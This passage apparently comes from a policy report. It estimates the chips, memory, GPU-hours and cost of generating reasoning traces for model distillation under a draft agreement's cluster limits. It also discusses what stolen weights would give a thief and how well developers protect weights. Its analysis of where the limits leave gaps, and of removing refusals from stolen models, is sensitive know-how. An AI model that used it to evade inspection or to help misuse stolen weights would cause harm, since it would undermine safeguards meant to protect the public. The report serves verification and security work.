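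Whether a teacher needs a declared facility can therefore depend on the choice of chip. SGLang's documentation lists sixteen H20s, eight MI300Xs and thirty-two L40Ss among the clusters that can run the DeepSeek-V3 design. Each of these clusters has 1,536 GB of memory, so each would need a declared facility, though all three are below 16 H100-equivalents. Eight H200s can run the same design without a declared facility.

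The memory limit matters most for Kimi K3. Under the earlier draft, which limited only computing power, an operator could have kept sixteen H200s with 2,256 GB of memory, more than enough for K3's files. Under the current draft, no undeclared cluster can hold all of K3's published weights in accelerator memory. V4-Pro still fits, so the limit currently excludes one of the strongest open models and allows another.

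That threshold will change if developers get the same ability from smaller files. An inspector would also need a conversion for chips outside the table. For example, TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

### Desktops and processor memory

A large teacher can run with far less GPU memory if speed doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues mention a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000, that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. Such systems keep most of the experts in ordinary processor memory, which is cheap and plentiful but slow. With 4-bit weights, generating 20 tokens per second requires reading about 370 GB of weights per second. An H100 can read roughly nine times as much from its own memory.

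Large-memory desktops work on the same principle. R1 at 4 bits would need one with around 400 GB of memory. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the smaller DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters, which runs at 20 to 40 tokens per second on personal computers that have the processor and AI accelerator on one chip.

At 20 tokens per second, the standard job would take ten years. Finishing it in a month would require more than 120 of the $10,000 servers. Together they would cost about $1.2 million, over twice the price of sixteen H100s in 2025.

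Running several traces at once on each server wouldn't help much. With eight traces, the tokens being generated at each step rarely use the same experts, so if routing is even, the processor still reads about 90% as much expert data per token as it does for one trace. Memory traffic per token falls sharply only with much larger batches, which need more computing power than a processor has.

The slow server is practical for a small dataset. It could generate a thousand 8,000-token traces, the number in s1K, in less than five days.

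The draft agreement's limit applies to accelerator memory, so it would presumably not count the memory of a server that runs a model without an accelerator. SGLang's documentation lists an Intel server processor, the Xeon 6980P, that can run the DeepSeek-V3 design this way. This matters little while such servers are so slow, but it would matter more if processors gained much faster memory.

### SYNTHETIC-2 and models split over the internet

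Several owners can also pool their chips over the internet. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes one such system, which splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each computer one stage. Each computer runs its layers and sends the result to the next, until the last one picks a token and returns it to the first. In R1, the result passed between stages is only about 14 kilobytes per token, so an ordinary internet connection can carry it.

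Delay is the bigger problem. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so R1's weights alone would fill 28 cards, and 35 would be more realistic with room for a cache. If each message between cards took 30 milliseconds, each token would spend about a second in transit, and an 8,000-token trace would take more than two hours. The group could generate many traces at once, but only as many as its spare memory could hold.

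Prime Intellect, a company that organises contributed computing power, launched SYNTHETIC-2 in June 2025 as a public project to generate reasoning data. Anyone could contribute hardware, from a home computer to a large cluster. Seventeen days later, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) announced four million traces from 1,253 GPUs. It gave "frontier-size" R1 as the main example of a model too big for one machine. The details don't support the conclusion that pooled gaming cards can replace a server.

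R1 wrote only a small share of the traces. At launch, Prime Intellect planned to have R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, answer every task, but the model answered only a smaller set of difficult tasks meant for supervised fine-tuning. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2*, the dataset's download page, lists 169,000 of these answers, or about 4% of the four million traces. Checks accepted 105,000 of the 169,000, or 62%.

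Nearly all the other traces must have come from the three smaller models that Prime Intellect used to measure task difficulty. These had 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the two smallest need about 8 and 16 GB of memory, so each fits on a single gaming card.

More than half of the contributed GPUs were data-centre chips. The contributors included 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each, for a total of 736 chips. The other 517 GPUs included many gaming cards.

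Prime Intellect says R1-0528 could run on one server of eight H200s, or on two servers of eight A100s or H100s each, connected over the internet. The sample configuration it published allows only the single H200 server. The two-server setup may have run under another configuration, but neither setup includes a gaming card. SYNTHETIC-2 therefore shows that volunteers can supply enough servers for a large teacher, but it is weak evidence that they can run one on home computers.

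An earlier project is a better precedent for the standard job. In February 2025, Prime Intellect (2025) released two million R1 traces, two and a half times the number in the standard job. Contributed servers with eight H200s each generated all of them. The project capped each reply at 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% of replies reached the cap, and most of those were wrong. Filtering left 900,000 traces, or 45%, for fine-tuning.

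Each of these servers is within the draft agreement's limits, but owners may keep them undeclared only if they don't pool them into a larger cluster. It's unclear whether separate servers that take questions from one queue, like the 49 with H200s in SYNTHETIC-2, count as pooled. Each could run the whole model, so they would need no fast connection between them, but together they would do the work of a 392-chip cluster. To cover this case, the agreement would have to define a cluster by who directs the work as well as by how the chips connect.

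Prime Intellect also had to stop contributors from cheating, for example by running a cheaper model and claiming credit for R1. Its software, TOPLOC, records a compact fingerprint of the calculations behind each answer, which a verifier can check with about a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to generate the answer again. The fingerprint changes if someone alters the model, the prompt or the precision. An inspector could use similar records to check a developer's account of which teacher generated a dataset, but only if the developer had created them during generation.

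## From tokens to GPU-hours

Counting operations gives the least hardware time that the standard job could take. R1 performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so 6.4 billion tokens require

2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 6.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 5% of 10²² FLOP, the lowest training threshold in the draft agreement. One H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would take 133 hours, and sixteen would take just over eight hours.

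The rule of thumb leaves out attention to earlier text, which takes more computation as a trace grows. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) lists the operations in each part of R1. By its formulas, attention adds at least 50 billion operations per token halfway through an 8,000-token trace, on top of the 74 billion from the rule of thumb. The whole job then takes closer to 8 or 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still less than a tenth of the threshold.

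Real runs on H100s take at least five times as long as the 133 hours, and sometimes hundreds of times as long. A better estimate starts from a measured speed:

GPU-hours = generated tokens ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

The difficulty is choosing the speed, since published figures for R1 and its sister model V3 differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Why decode is slow

Memory bandwidth limits decoding, so the data that the chips must read gives a more realistic minimum. With 550 traces in progress, sixteen H100s together read about 995 GB of weights and cache to add one token to each trace. Each H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second, so this takes at least 19 milliseconds. At that pace the standard job takes 60 hours, or 960 GPU-hours, which is seven times the arithmetic minimum.

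Larger batches make the job faster. Once a batch has a hundred or so traces, it uses nearly all of R1's experts, so each further trace adds little to the data read from memory beyond its own cache.

The cache limits how many traces can run at once. When Mazurek and Schreiber gave competition maths problems to a DeepSeek model on 32 H100s, total speed stopped rising at about 1,024 simultaneous traces. Beyond that, the software had to evict some traces from memory to make room for others. The same machines could hold at most 279 texts of 32,768 tokens at once.

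Adding chips helps because each one stores a smaller part of the weights and has more room for cache. But it also creates traffic between chips, since each token uses nine experts in most layers and these may be on nine different chips. An H100 can send 450 GB per second to other chips in its server, but about 50 GB per second to chips in other servers.

The work is also uneven across chips. If an operator spreads R1's experts evenly over sixteen H100s, the chip with the shared expert handles about 2.7 times as much data as the others, which sit idle until it finishes. Operators can reduce this imbalance by keeping extra copies of busy experts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that such balancing made decode 2.5 times as fast in a test on 72 chips.

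### OpenR1: 32,000 GPU-hours

Hugging Face used 512 H100s to generate its 800,000 R1 traces in February 2025. Each GPU produced 15 traces per hour with vLLM and 25 after a switch to SGLang. At the higher rate, 800,000 traces take 32,000 GPU-hours, which is 2.6 days on 512 GPUs or 83 days on 16. At the lower rate, 16 GPUs would need 139 days.

If the traces averaged 8,000 tokens, 25 traces per hour is only 56 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, the chips were using about 0.4% of their arithmetic capacity.

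R1 was three weeks old at the time, and the software for running it was immature. One of the project's engineers said in a comment that they had measured the first rate on four servers instead of two to keep the cache from running out of memory. OpenR1 is a reasonable guide to what a capable team gets when it starts soon after a model's release and doesn't stop to optimise, but a poor one to what the same chips can do now.

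### DeepSeek's own service

In the same month, DeepSeek published figures for the servers that ran R1 and V3 for its customers. These used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. According to Mishra (2025), in *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, each eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens per second. That is 1,850 per chip, or 33 times Hugging Face's better rate, and the standard job would take 960 GPU-hours. (The match with the memory estimate for sixteen H100s is a coincidence.)

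DeepSeek's daily totals give a higher number. DeepSeek reported 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours from an average of 226.75 servers, in a statement reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. That is 8,600 tokens per second per server, or about 1,700 GPU-hours for the standard job.

The difference comes from prefill. DeepSeek processes prompts and generates replies on separate servers, and that day its customers sent 608 billion input tokens. Processing them at the reported 73,700 tokens per second would occupy 95 servers all day, and generating 168 billion tokens at 14,800 per second would occupy another 131. The total is almost exactly the whole fleet.

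The standard job has one prompt token for every eighty generated, while DeepSeek's customers sent 3.6 prompt tokens for every token they received. One server could process all of the job's prompts in under half an hour. The better estimate for this job on DeepSeek's system is therefore 960 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,900 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

A small operator can't copy this system. DeepSeek spreads one working copy of the model over 18 servers for decode and another over four servers for prefill. The 22 servers hold 176 chips, eleven times as many as the draft agreement allows outside a declared facility.

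### SGLang and vLLM on large clusters

A few months later, SGLang's developers reproduced most of DeepSeek's design with openly available software. They tested decode on nine of their twelve servers, each with eight H100s. LMSYS reports 22,282 tokens per second per server, which would reduce the standard job to 640 GPU-hours.

This result counts only the decode servers and assumes that other servers can supply all the prefill these need. Leaving out prefill hardly matters for short maths questions. The length of the text matters more. Each chip was extending 256 texts that started at 2,000 tokens, which takes about 36 GB of cache. Standard traces average 4,000 tokens over their lifetime, so 256 of them would take 72 GB, more than an H100 has left after loading its share of the weights.

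The test closest to the standard job used texts of 4,000 tokens, with half as many texts per chip, and reached 17,373 tokens per second per server. At that speed, the job would take 820 GPU-hours. But the test was partly simulated, because SGLang could not yet fully combine its large-scale design with a feature that drafts extra tokens. The developers imitated the feature with dummy calculations and assumed that the model would accept 70% of the drafts. DeepSeek's speed is lower but safer to rely on, since it comes from real traffic with an average of 4,989 tokens in the cache.

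In December 2025, vLLM reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in deployments across several servers, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. At that speed the job takes 810 GPU-hours.

### Newer chips and a newer teacher

The newest chips are several times faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reports 13,386 tokens per second per GB200 chip with the experts in 4-bit precision. At that speed, 48 chips would finish the standard job in under three hours. At the model's original precision, each chip produces 9,087 tokens per second. Both results are again for decode alone, with inputs of 2,000 tokens. Each chip processed 1,408 texts at once, and reducing this to 768, about as many as fit at 4,000 tokens, lowered the speed by only a tenth.

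MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests from the industry group MLCommons, times the whole task, including prefill. Its "offline" test gives the system all the questions at once, much as a distiller would. NVIDIA reported 5,842 tokens per second per GB300 chip in September 2025. In the next round, in April 2026, the same type of system reached 9,821 per chip, according to Wccftech, so better software had increased speed by 68% in about seven months. NVIDIA's largest entry in that round, a 288-chip system, generated 2.5 million tokens per second, enough to complete the standard job in 43 minutes.

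Cloud companies get similar results on the machines they rent out. In July 2026, CoreWeave reported 6,496 tokens per second per chip, using 68 GB200s and 16,384 simultaneous requests.

| System | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | GPU-hours for the standard job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, February 2025 | 512 H100 | 56 | 32,000 |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | 144 H800 for decode | 1,850 | 960 |
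| vLLM, December 2025 | H200, several servers | 2,200 | 810 |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | 72 H100 for decode | 2,785 | 640 |
| CoreWeave, July 2026 | 68 GB200 | 6,496 | 270 |
| NVIDIA, April 2026, from Wccftech | 72 GB300 | 9,821 | 180 |
| LMSYS, 4-bit experts | 48 GB200 for decode | 13,386 | 130 |

Every system in the table is well above the draft agreement's limits. Even the 48 GB200s count as more than 100 H100-equivalents.

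The job now costs less, even with a better teacher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, a third more than R1. Shan and colleagues calculated in June 2026 that running it on a GB300 system costs $0.156 per million output tokens, even when every user receives 50 tokens per second. At that rate, the standard job would cost about $1,000, roughly half what it would have cost DeepSeek with R1 in early 2025.

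But a new model may run badly for its first few weeks. V4-Pro became more than 100 times as fast on AMD's MI355X in the 26 days after its release. For more than a week, NVIDIA's program for running models, TensorRT-LLM, could produce invalid text from V4-Pro without crashing, because part of its code assumed a smaller model. A developer who started a large job that week could have spent thousands of GPU-hours on useless traces, so waiting a month is often cheaper.

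### Speeds that don't fit the job

Many published speeds count input tokens as well as output. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 1,388 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 30 tokens per second. The figure comes from InferenceX, the company's public benchmark, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000. So only a ninth of the total, about 154 tokens per second, is generated text.

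Treating all 1,388 tokens as output gives an estimate of 1,300 GPU-hours for the standard job, while using 154 gives 11,500. Both estimates are wrong because the chips in the test spent much of their time processing long prompts, and the standard job has hardly any long prompts. MLPerf's figures are a better match because they include only generated tokens.

A chip's total throughput also depends on how fast it serves each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that larger batches cost less per token but serve each user more slowly. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the chip's total from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

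Serving each user faster reduces the throughput per chip, and the effect is especially strong for R1 on H100s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 116 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 30 tokens per second, and a peak of 1,376 with no minimum speed per user. A chatbot company needs that minimum because people are waiting for their answers, but a distiller can tolerate slow responses, so the estimate should use the throughput for large batches.

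### Sixteen H100s or eight H200s

For an installation within the draft agreement's limits, the most useful figure is the baseline in LMSYS' H100 test, which ran each copy of the model on a pair of servers with sixteen H100s in total. The large system was 5.2 times as fast per server, so each server in a pair generated about 4,300 tokens per second. At 8,600 tokens per second for the pair, the standard job takes 8.6 days and 3,300 GPU-hours.

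LMSYS credits most of the large system's advantage to batches four times as large, so the pair was probably processing about a thousand texts at once. Each text would grow by roughly eight tokens per second, so an 8,000-token trace would take about 16 minutes.

The baseline also used inputs of 2,000 tokens. If those inputs filled the available memory, only half as many traces averaging 4,000 tokens would fit, and the speed could fall by almost half. The job would then take about 17 days. A careful operator could probably avoid some of this loss, and SGLang has improved since May 2025, so 17 days is a conservative estimate for a well-run cluster.

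A single server with eight H200s does at least as well. In the offline test, NVIDIA reported 1,253 tokens per second per chip, or about 10,000 for the server, so the job would take 7.4 days. MLCommons has not verified this result. In MLPerf's "server" test, where replies must arrive within time limits, the speed was 556 tokens per second per chip, and the job would take 17 days. The H200 server has half as many chips as the pair of H100 servers, but each chip has more room for cache, and no data has to cross the slow links between servers.

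| Cluster | Time | GPU-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s | 9 to 17 days | 3,300 to 6,600 | $5,900 to $11,800 |
| Eight H200s | 7 to 17 days | 1,400 to 3,200 | $2,900 to $6,600 |

The rents use SemiAnalysis' retail prices of $1.78 per hour for an H100 and $2.05 for an H200. Large cloud companies pay about a third less. Setting up and testing the software would take extra time, but even the highest rent is less than a tenth of the $128,320 that the same number of tokens costs from Claude Fable 5.2 at the batch price.

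A test on weaker chips supports these estimates. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran R1 on sixteen H20s for the Chinese company Ant Group. The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power but reads memory about a fifth faster. The H20s reached 714 tokens per second per chip with inputs of 4,096 tokens, so the standard job would take 6.5 days. They were about a third faster than LMSYS's baseline H100s, partly because the software was newer.

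Using more chips per copy of the model did not always increase throughput per chip. With 32 traces per chip, Zhang and colleagues measured 675 tokens per second per chip when they spread the experts over 16 H20s, and 585 when they spread them over 32. The extra traffic between servers slowed generation more than the saved memory sped it up.

According to the draft agreement's notes, 10²² FLOP of training takes sixteen H100s 7.3 days. In that time, the same GPUs could generate roughly 340,000 to 680,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each.

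Applying the notes' assumption about training speed to trace generation gives an estimate of about eight hours for the standard job, which really takes 25 to 50 times as long. Training R1's 70-billion-parameter student takes about ten times as many FLOP as generating the standard job's traces, but less time on the same sixteen chips. A limit in FLOP is therefore a poor guide to how long a cluster has been generating text.

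The slow cables that inspectors could install would rule out the fastest large systems and probably slow down a pair of H100 servers, but would not affect a single H200 server.

### Four of the newest chips

The gap between large and small clusters may be narrower for GB300s. Four of them fit within both of the agreement's limits. R1 takes roughly 400 GB in 4-bit form, including scaling factors and the layers kept at higher precision. That leaves room on each chip for about 500 average-length traces, twice as many as each H100 handled in LMSYS' large test.

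If the four chips reached only 4,024 tokens per second each, the per-chip rate NVIDIA reported for a 72-chip GB200 system in 2025, they would finish the standard job in 4.6 days. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives a retail price of $3 per hour for the closely related B300. At that price, renting all four chips for the job would cost about $1,300.

This is an estimate, and a small group of chips might not reach that speed. One result from Shan and colleagues suggests it could, since part of a threefold speed-up for V4-Pro on B300s came from spreading the experts over four chips instead of eight. If the estimate is about right, a cluster that needs no declaration could generate more than a million traces a month.

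### Longer traces

Generation time rises faster than trace length. If the average trace is twice as long, the teacher has to generate twice as many tokens, and only half as many traces fit in memory at once. In the worst case, the job takes four times as long.

Agentic traces take the most time per token. Sixteen H100s can hold only about 56 research traces of the average *IdeaTrail* length at once, compared with 550 maths traces. For each token they generate, they must read almost 16 GB from memory instead of 1.8 GB, which takes nearly nine times as long. If the teacher generates 11,000 tokens per trace, 100,000 such traces would keep the cluster busy for about one and a half times as long as the standard job, despite containing only a sixth as much generated text.

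That figure leaves out prefill and the time agents spend waiting for tools. While an agent waits, the operator must either keep its cache in memory, which blocks other traces, or move it elsewhere and reload it. Discarding the cache would require a lot of recomputation. In the recorded programming sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for a newer benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply up to 99% of a typical input.

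### A faster run with a smaller teacher

Griot and colleagues had a teacher answer 345,383 questions in about 43.5 hours on a single server with eight H100s. That is 348 GPU-hours, or almost 1,000 questions per GPU-hour, about forty times Hugging Face's better rate. At that rate, the standard job of 800,000 traces would take only about 800 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on one such server.

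But the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, less than half as many as R1. At 8 bits its weights take about 400 GB, so it fits on a server that is too small for R1. The traces were also much shorter, because most of the questions were multiple-choice problems in medicine and basic maths. The correct traces averaged about 2,500 tokens.

If all the attempts had this average length, the server generated about 5,500 tokens per second. At that speed, the standard job would take 13.5 days and 2,600 GPU-hours, even with the smaller teacher. The actual speed was probably somewhat higher, since wrong answers tend to be longer and some questions may have taken several attempts. Shorter traces account for a factor of about three in the fortyfold advantage over Hugging Face, and the other factor of twelve comes from the smaller model and a year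 or more of software improvements.

Griot and colleagues used 281 GPU-hours to train all 55 of their students, less than the teacher's single pass through the questions took. Shortening the traces took another 76 GPU-hours. Training was therefore only 40% of the total, and an inspector who looked only for training would have missed most of the computation.

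## What stolen weights would add

Hardware needs are harder to estimate for a stolen model than for an open one, because outsiders don't know how large the closed models are and a thief might not have the software that runs them.

### What a thief would gain

The obvious gain is a better teacher, but closed models have only a short lead over open ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another open Chinese model, can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. A stolen teacher would be most useful for problems that no open model can solve yet, and it would probably lose much of its advantage within a year.

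The lead can be larger when a developer doesn't sell its best model to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to only a small group of companies (Miller, 2026, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*). Ordinary API customers couldn't use it as a teacher.

A thief would also get the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI withhold from customers. In Anthropic's own test, training on full reasoning produced a better student than training on summaries. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers move OpenAI's reasoning traces between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

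Weights also give access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas a written trace records only the token it picked. If the teacher gave "so" 60% and "therefore" 35%, a student that sees only the text learns that "so" was right. A student that sees the probabilities learns that "therefore" was nearly as good. The quantity to minimise becomes

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

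where qₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and pₜ(v) is the student's.

R1's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so storing the probability of every token at each position, at two bytes each, would take 1,650 TB for the standard job. Keeping only the twenty most likely tokens at each position would take about 770 GB, compared with 26 GB for the text alone. Training on probabilities is also simplest when the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which a stolen model and an open student probably wouldn't. DeepSeek's students did well without any probabilities, and an open teacher provides them too, so getting them is a weak reason to steal a closed model.

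Finally, no provider would see the prompts. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, likewise says that open weights are harder to monitor than a model behind an API. The thief wouldn't face account bans and could train away the refusals that keep Fable 5.2 from answering many biology and cybersecurity questions.

### What the weights leave out

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state like Russia couldn't profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Generating a single dataset takes far less hardware than running a public service, so a chip shortage would hinder a distiller less.

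Software could be the bigger obstacle. A weight file normally contains the names and dimensions of the model's arrays, so an engineer can often work out the number of layers and experts. The file may not show how the router chooses experts, how the model compresses its cache or the order of certain steps. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes such knowledge as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads.

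Software written to run one company's closed model might also not run another's. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a September 2026 test of how long models take to start replying. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for GPT-5.6 and almost in proportion to the length for Claude 5, so the two models probably process long texts differently.

Professional teams took weeks to get the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro running well on some chips, even with a published design and help from chip makers. A thief would start with less information and couldn't ask anyone for help, so Hugging Face's early rate of 56 tokens per second per chip is a better guide to the first weeks with a stolen model than the rates SGLang reached later. A thief who also took the developer's code would have a much easier time.

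### How outsiders estimate a closed model's size

Outsiders usually estimate a model's size from its speed and price. During decode with a large batch, the chips read nearly all the weights from memory at every step. If a service gives each user 100 tokens per second, one per step, each step lasts 10 milliseconds. Eight H200s can read at most 384 GB in that time, so a model running on them could have at most about 384 billion parameters at 8 bits. A system of 72 GB300s could read about 5,800 GB, fifteen times as much. Outsiders rarely know which system the provider uses, or whether its software produces several tokens per step, which would allow a still larger model.

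Price gives an even looser limit on a model's size. Shan and colleagues put the cost of running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.156 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges $40 for Fable 5.2. If Anthropic made no profit and costs rose in proportion to active parameters, Fable 5.2 would use about 12.6 trillion parameters for each token. That is 120 times as many as Kimi K3, so most of the price must cover something else. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found no simple relation between price and either total or active parameters, even among open models, whose sizes are public.

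Speed and price together give a better estimate of a model's size than either alone. In December 2024, GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 at most and cost $30. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) modelled how cheaply H200s could serve smaller versions of GPT-4 at various speeds, and concluded that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

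More recent methods test which facts a model has stored. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but a model can't deduce the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store it. Among 93 open models of known size, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li used this trend to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

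The slope also explains why the estimates are so imprecise. If a score is eight points too low, the estimated size is too small by a factor of 3.2. Refusals can easily cause an error that large. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, a seventh of the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. An earlier version of the paper, which subtracted points for wrong answers, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, twice the current estimate.

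Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models predict the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models remember such texts better, which lets Nikolić estimate a model's size, but only as a minimum. The minimums held for all sixteen open mixture-of-experts models in the test but were often far below the true size. For a Xiaomi model with a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion.

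| Model | Nikolić's minimum | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |

Li had only two open models above about a trillion parameters to calibrate with, so the ranges for the largest closed models should be even wider. None of these methods gives a good estimate of the number of active parameters, which determines how much computation a job takes.

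### Hardware for two and five trillion parameters

Two trillion and five trillion parameters are both reasonable assumptions for the size of a strong closed model. The next table applies the memory formula to both sizes, using 0.55 GB per billion parameters at 4 bits, as in the newest open models, and 1 GB at 8 bits. Chip counts are rounded up to whole servers of eight, with a tenth of the memory reserved for overhead and at least 280 GB left for the cache. The H20 is the slow chip with a lot of memory that Ant Group used for R1.

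| Assumed model | Weights | Newer chips needed | Their H100-equivalents | H20s needed | Their H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion, 4 bits | 1,100 GB | 8 B200 | 18 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 2 trillion, 8 bits | 2,000 GB | 16 B200 | 37 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 2,750 GB | 16 B300 | 37 to 40 | 40 | 6 |
| 5 trillion, 8 bits | 5,000 GB | 24 B300 | 55 to 60 | 64 | 9.6 |

Every cluster in the table exceeds the draft agreement's memory limit of 1,280 GB, so all of them would have to be in a declared facility. The clusters of newer chips also exceed the computing limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but the H20 clusters fall well below it. If the agreement limited only computing power, as its earlier version did, 64 H20s could hold a stolen model with five trillion parameters at 8 bits and remain undeclared.

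The smallest model comes close to fitting within both limits. Sixteen H100s could hold its weights with only about 50 GB left for the cache, but large batches need copies of the attention weights that would take up more than that. Kimi K3's tight fit on eight B300s suggests that real requirements may be somewhat higher throughout.

The uncertainty about size matters far more than these details. At the bottom of Li's size range for Fable 5, a 4-bit version would take about 600 GB of memory and run on one undeclared server with eight H200s. At the top, an 8-bit version would take 11,200 GB and need about 48 B300s, or more than 110 H100-equivalents. So an inspector who finds a single H200 server can't rule out a stolen frontier model from memory capacity alone.

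To estimate the computation, suppose that 4% of the parameters are active, which is typical of recent open models. The standard job then takes

2 × 80 × 10⁹ × 6.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

for the two-trillion model and 2.6 × 10²¹ for the five-trillion one, between a tenth and a quarter of the lowest training threshold. If a fifth of the larger model's parameters were active, the job would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That would exceed the threshold, but generating traces would still count as inference.

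If the software is mature and the gap between theoretical and actual speed is the same as for R1 on sixteen H100s, eight B200s would take about 16 to 33 days with the smaller model at 4 bits, and sixteen B300s about 20 to 40 days with the larger one. These figures are rough because a closed model's cache could be several times larger or smaller than R1's.

### How well developers protect weights

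The weights' large size helps a developer guard against theft. They fill hundreds or thousands of gigabytes, and the models in the table would be 40 to 190 times as large as all the text in the standard job. Few legitimate transfers out of a data centre are that big, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights, log every transfer and investigate unusual ones. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression can make stolen weights smaller, so these limits are not enough on their own.

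Weights can also be stored in places with weaker controls. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep them on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expects weights to increasingly stay inside data centres.

The standard measure of this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, each matched to a category of attacker.

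| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority |

The report covers 38 attack methods, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The highest security level, SL5, is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first version of a detailed standard for it, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national programme to reach it.

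Developers don't claim to be safe from the strongest attackers. Anthropic aimed its 2025 protections at criminals and most other groups outside government, and excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still described such insiders, and states using chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope", and added that no frontier developer could stop them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't tell from a recommendation what protection is in place.

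Outside assessments are a little harsher. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story and quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who considers this level of security far too low against China. Anthropic replied that RAND had made its assessments without seeing the company's internal systems. Reuters could not confirm the report.

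Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't easily tell a company just below SL3 from one just above it. But it applies only to whether criminals could steal the weights. Anthropic, the reviews and Rosen agree that a determined state might succeed.

### Known leaks

The two best-known leaks involved people who already had permission to use the weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them.

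In January 2024 an anonymous user posted Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. At 4 bits per weight, Miqu fits on a single H100.

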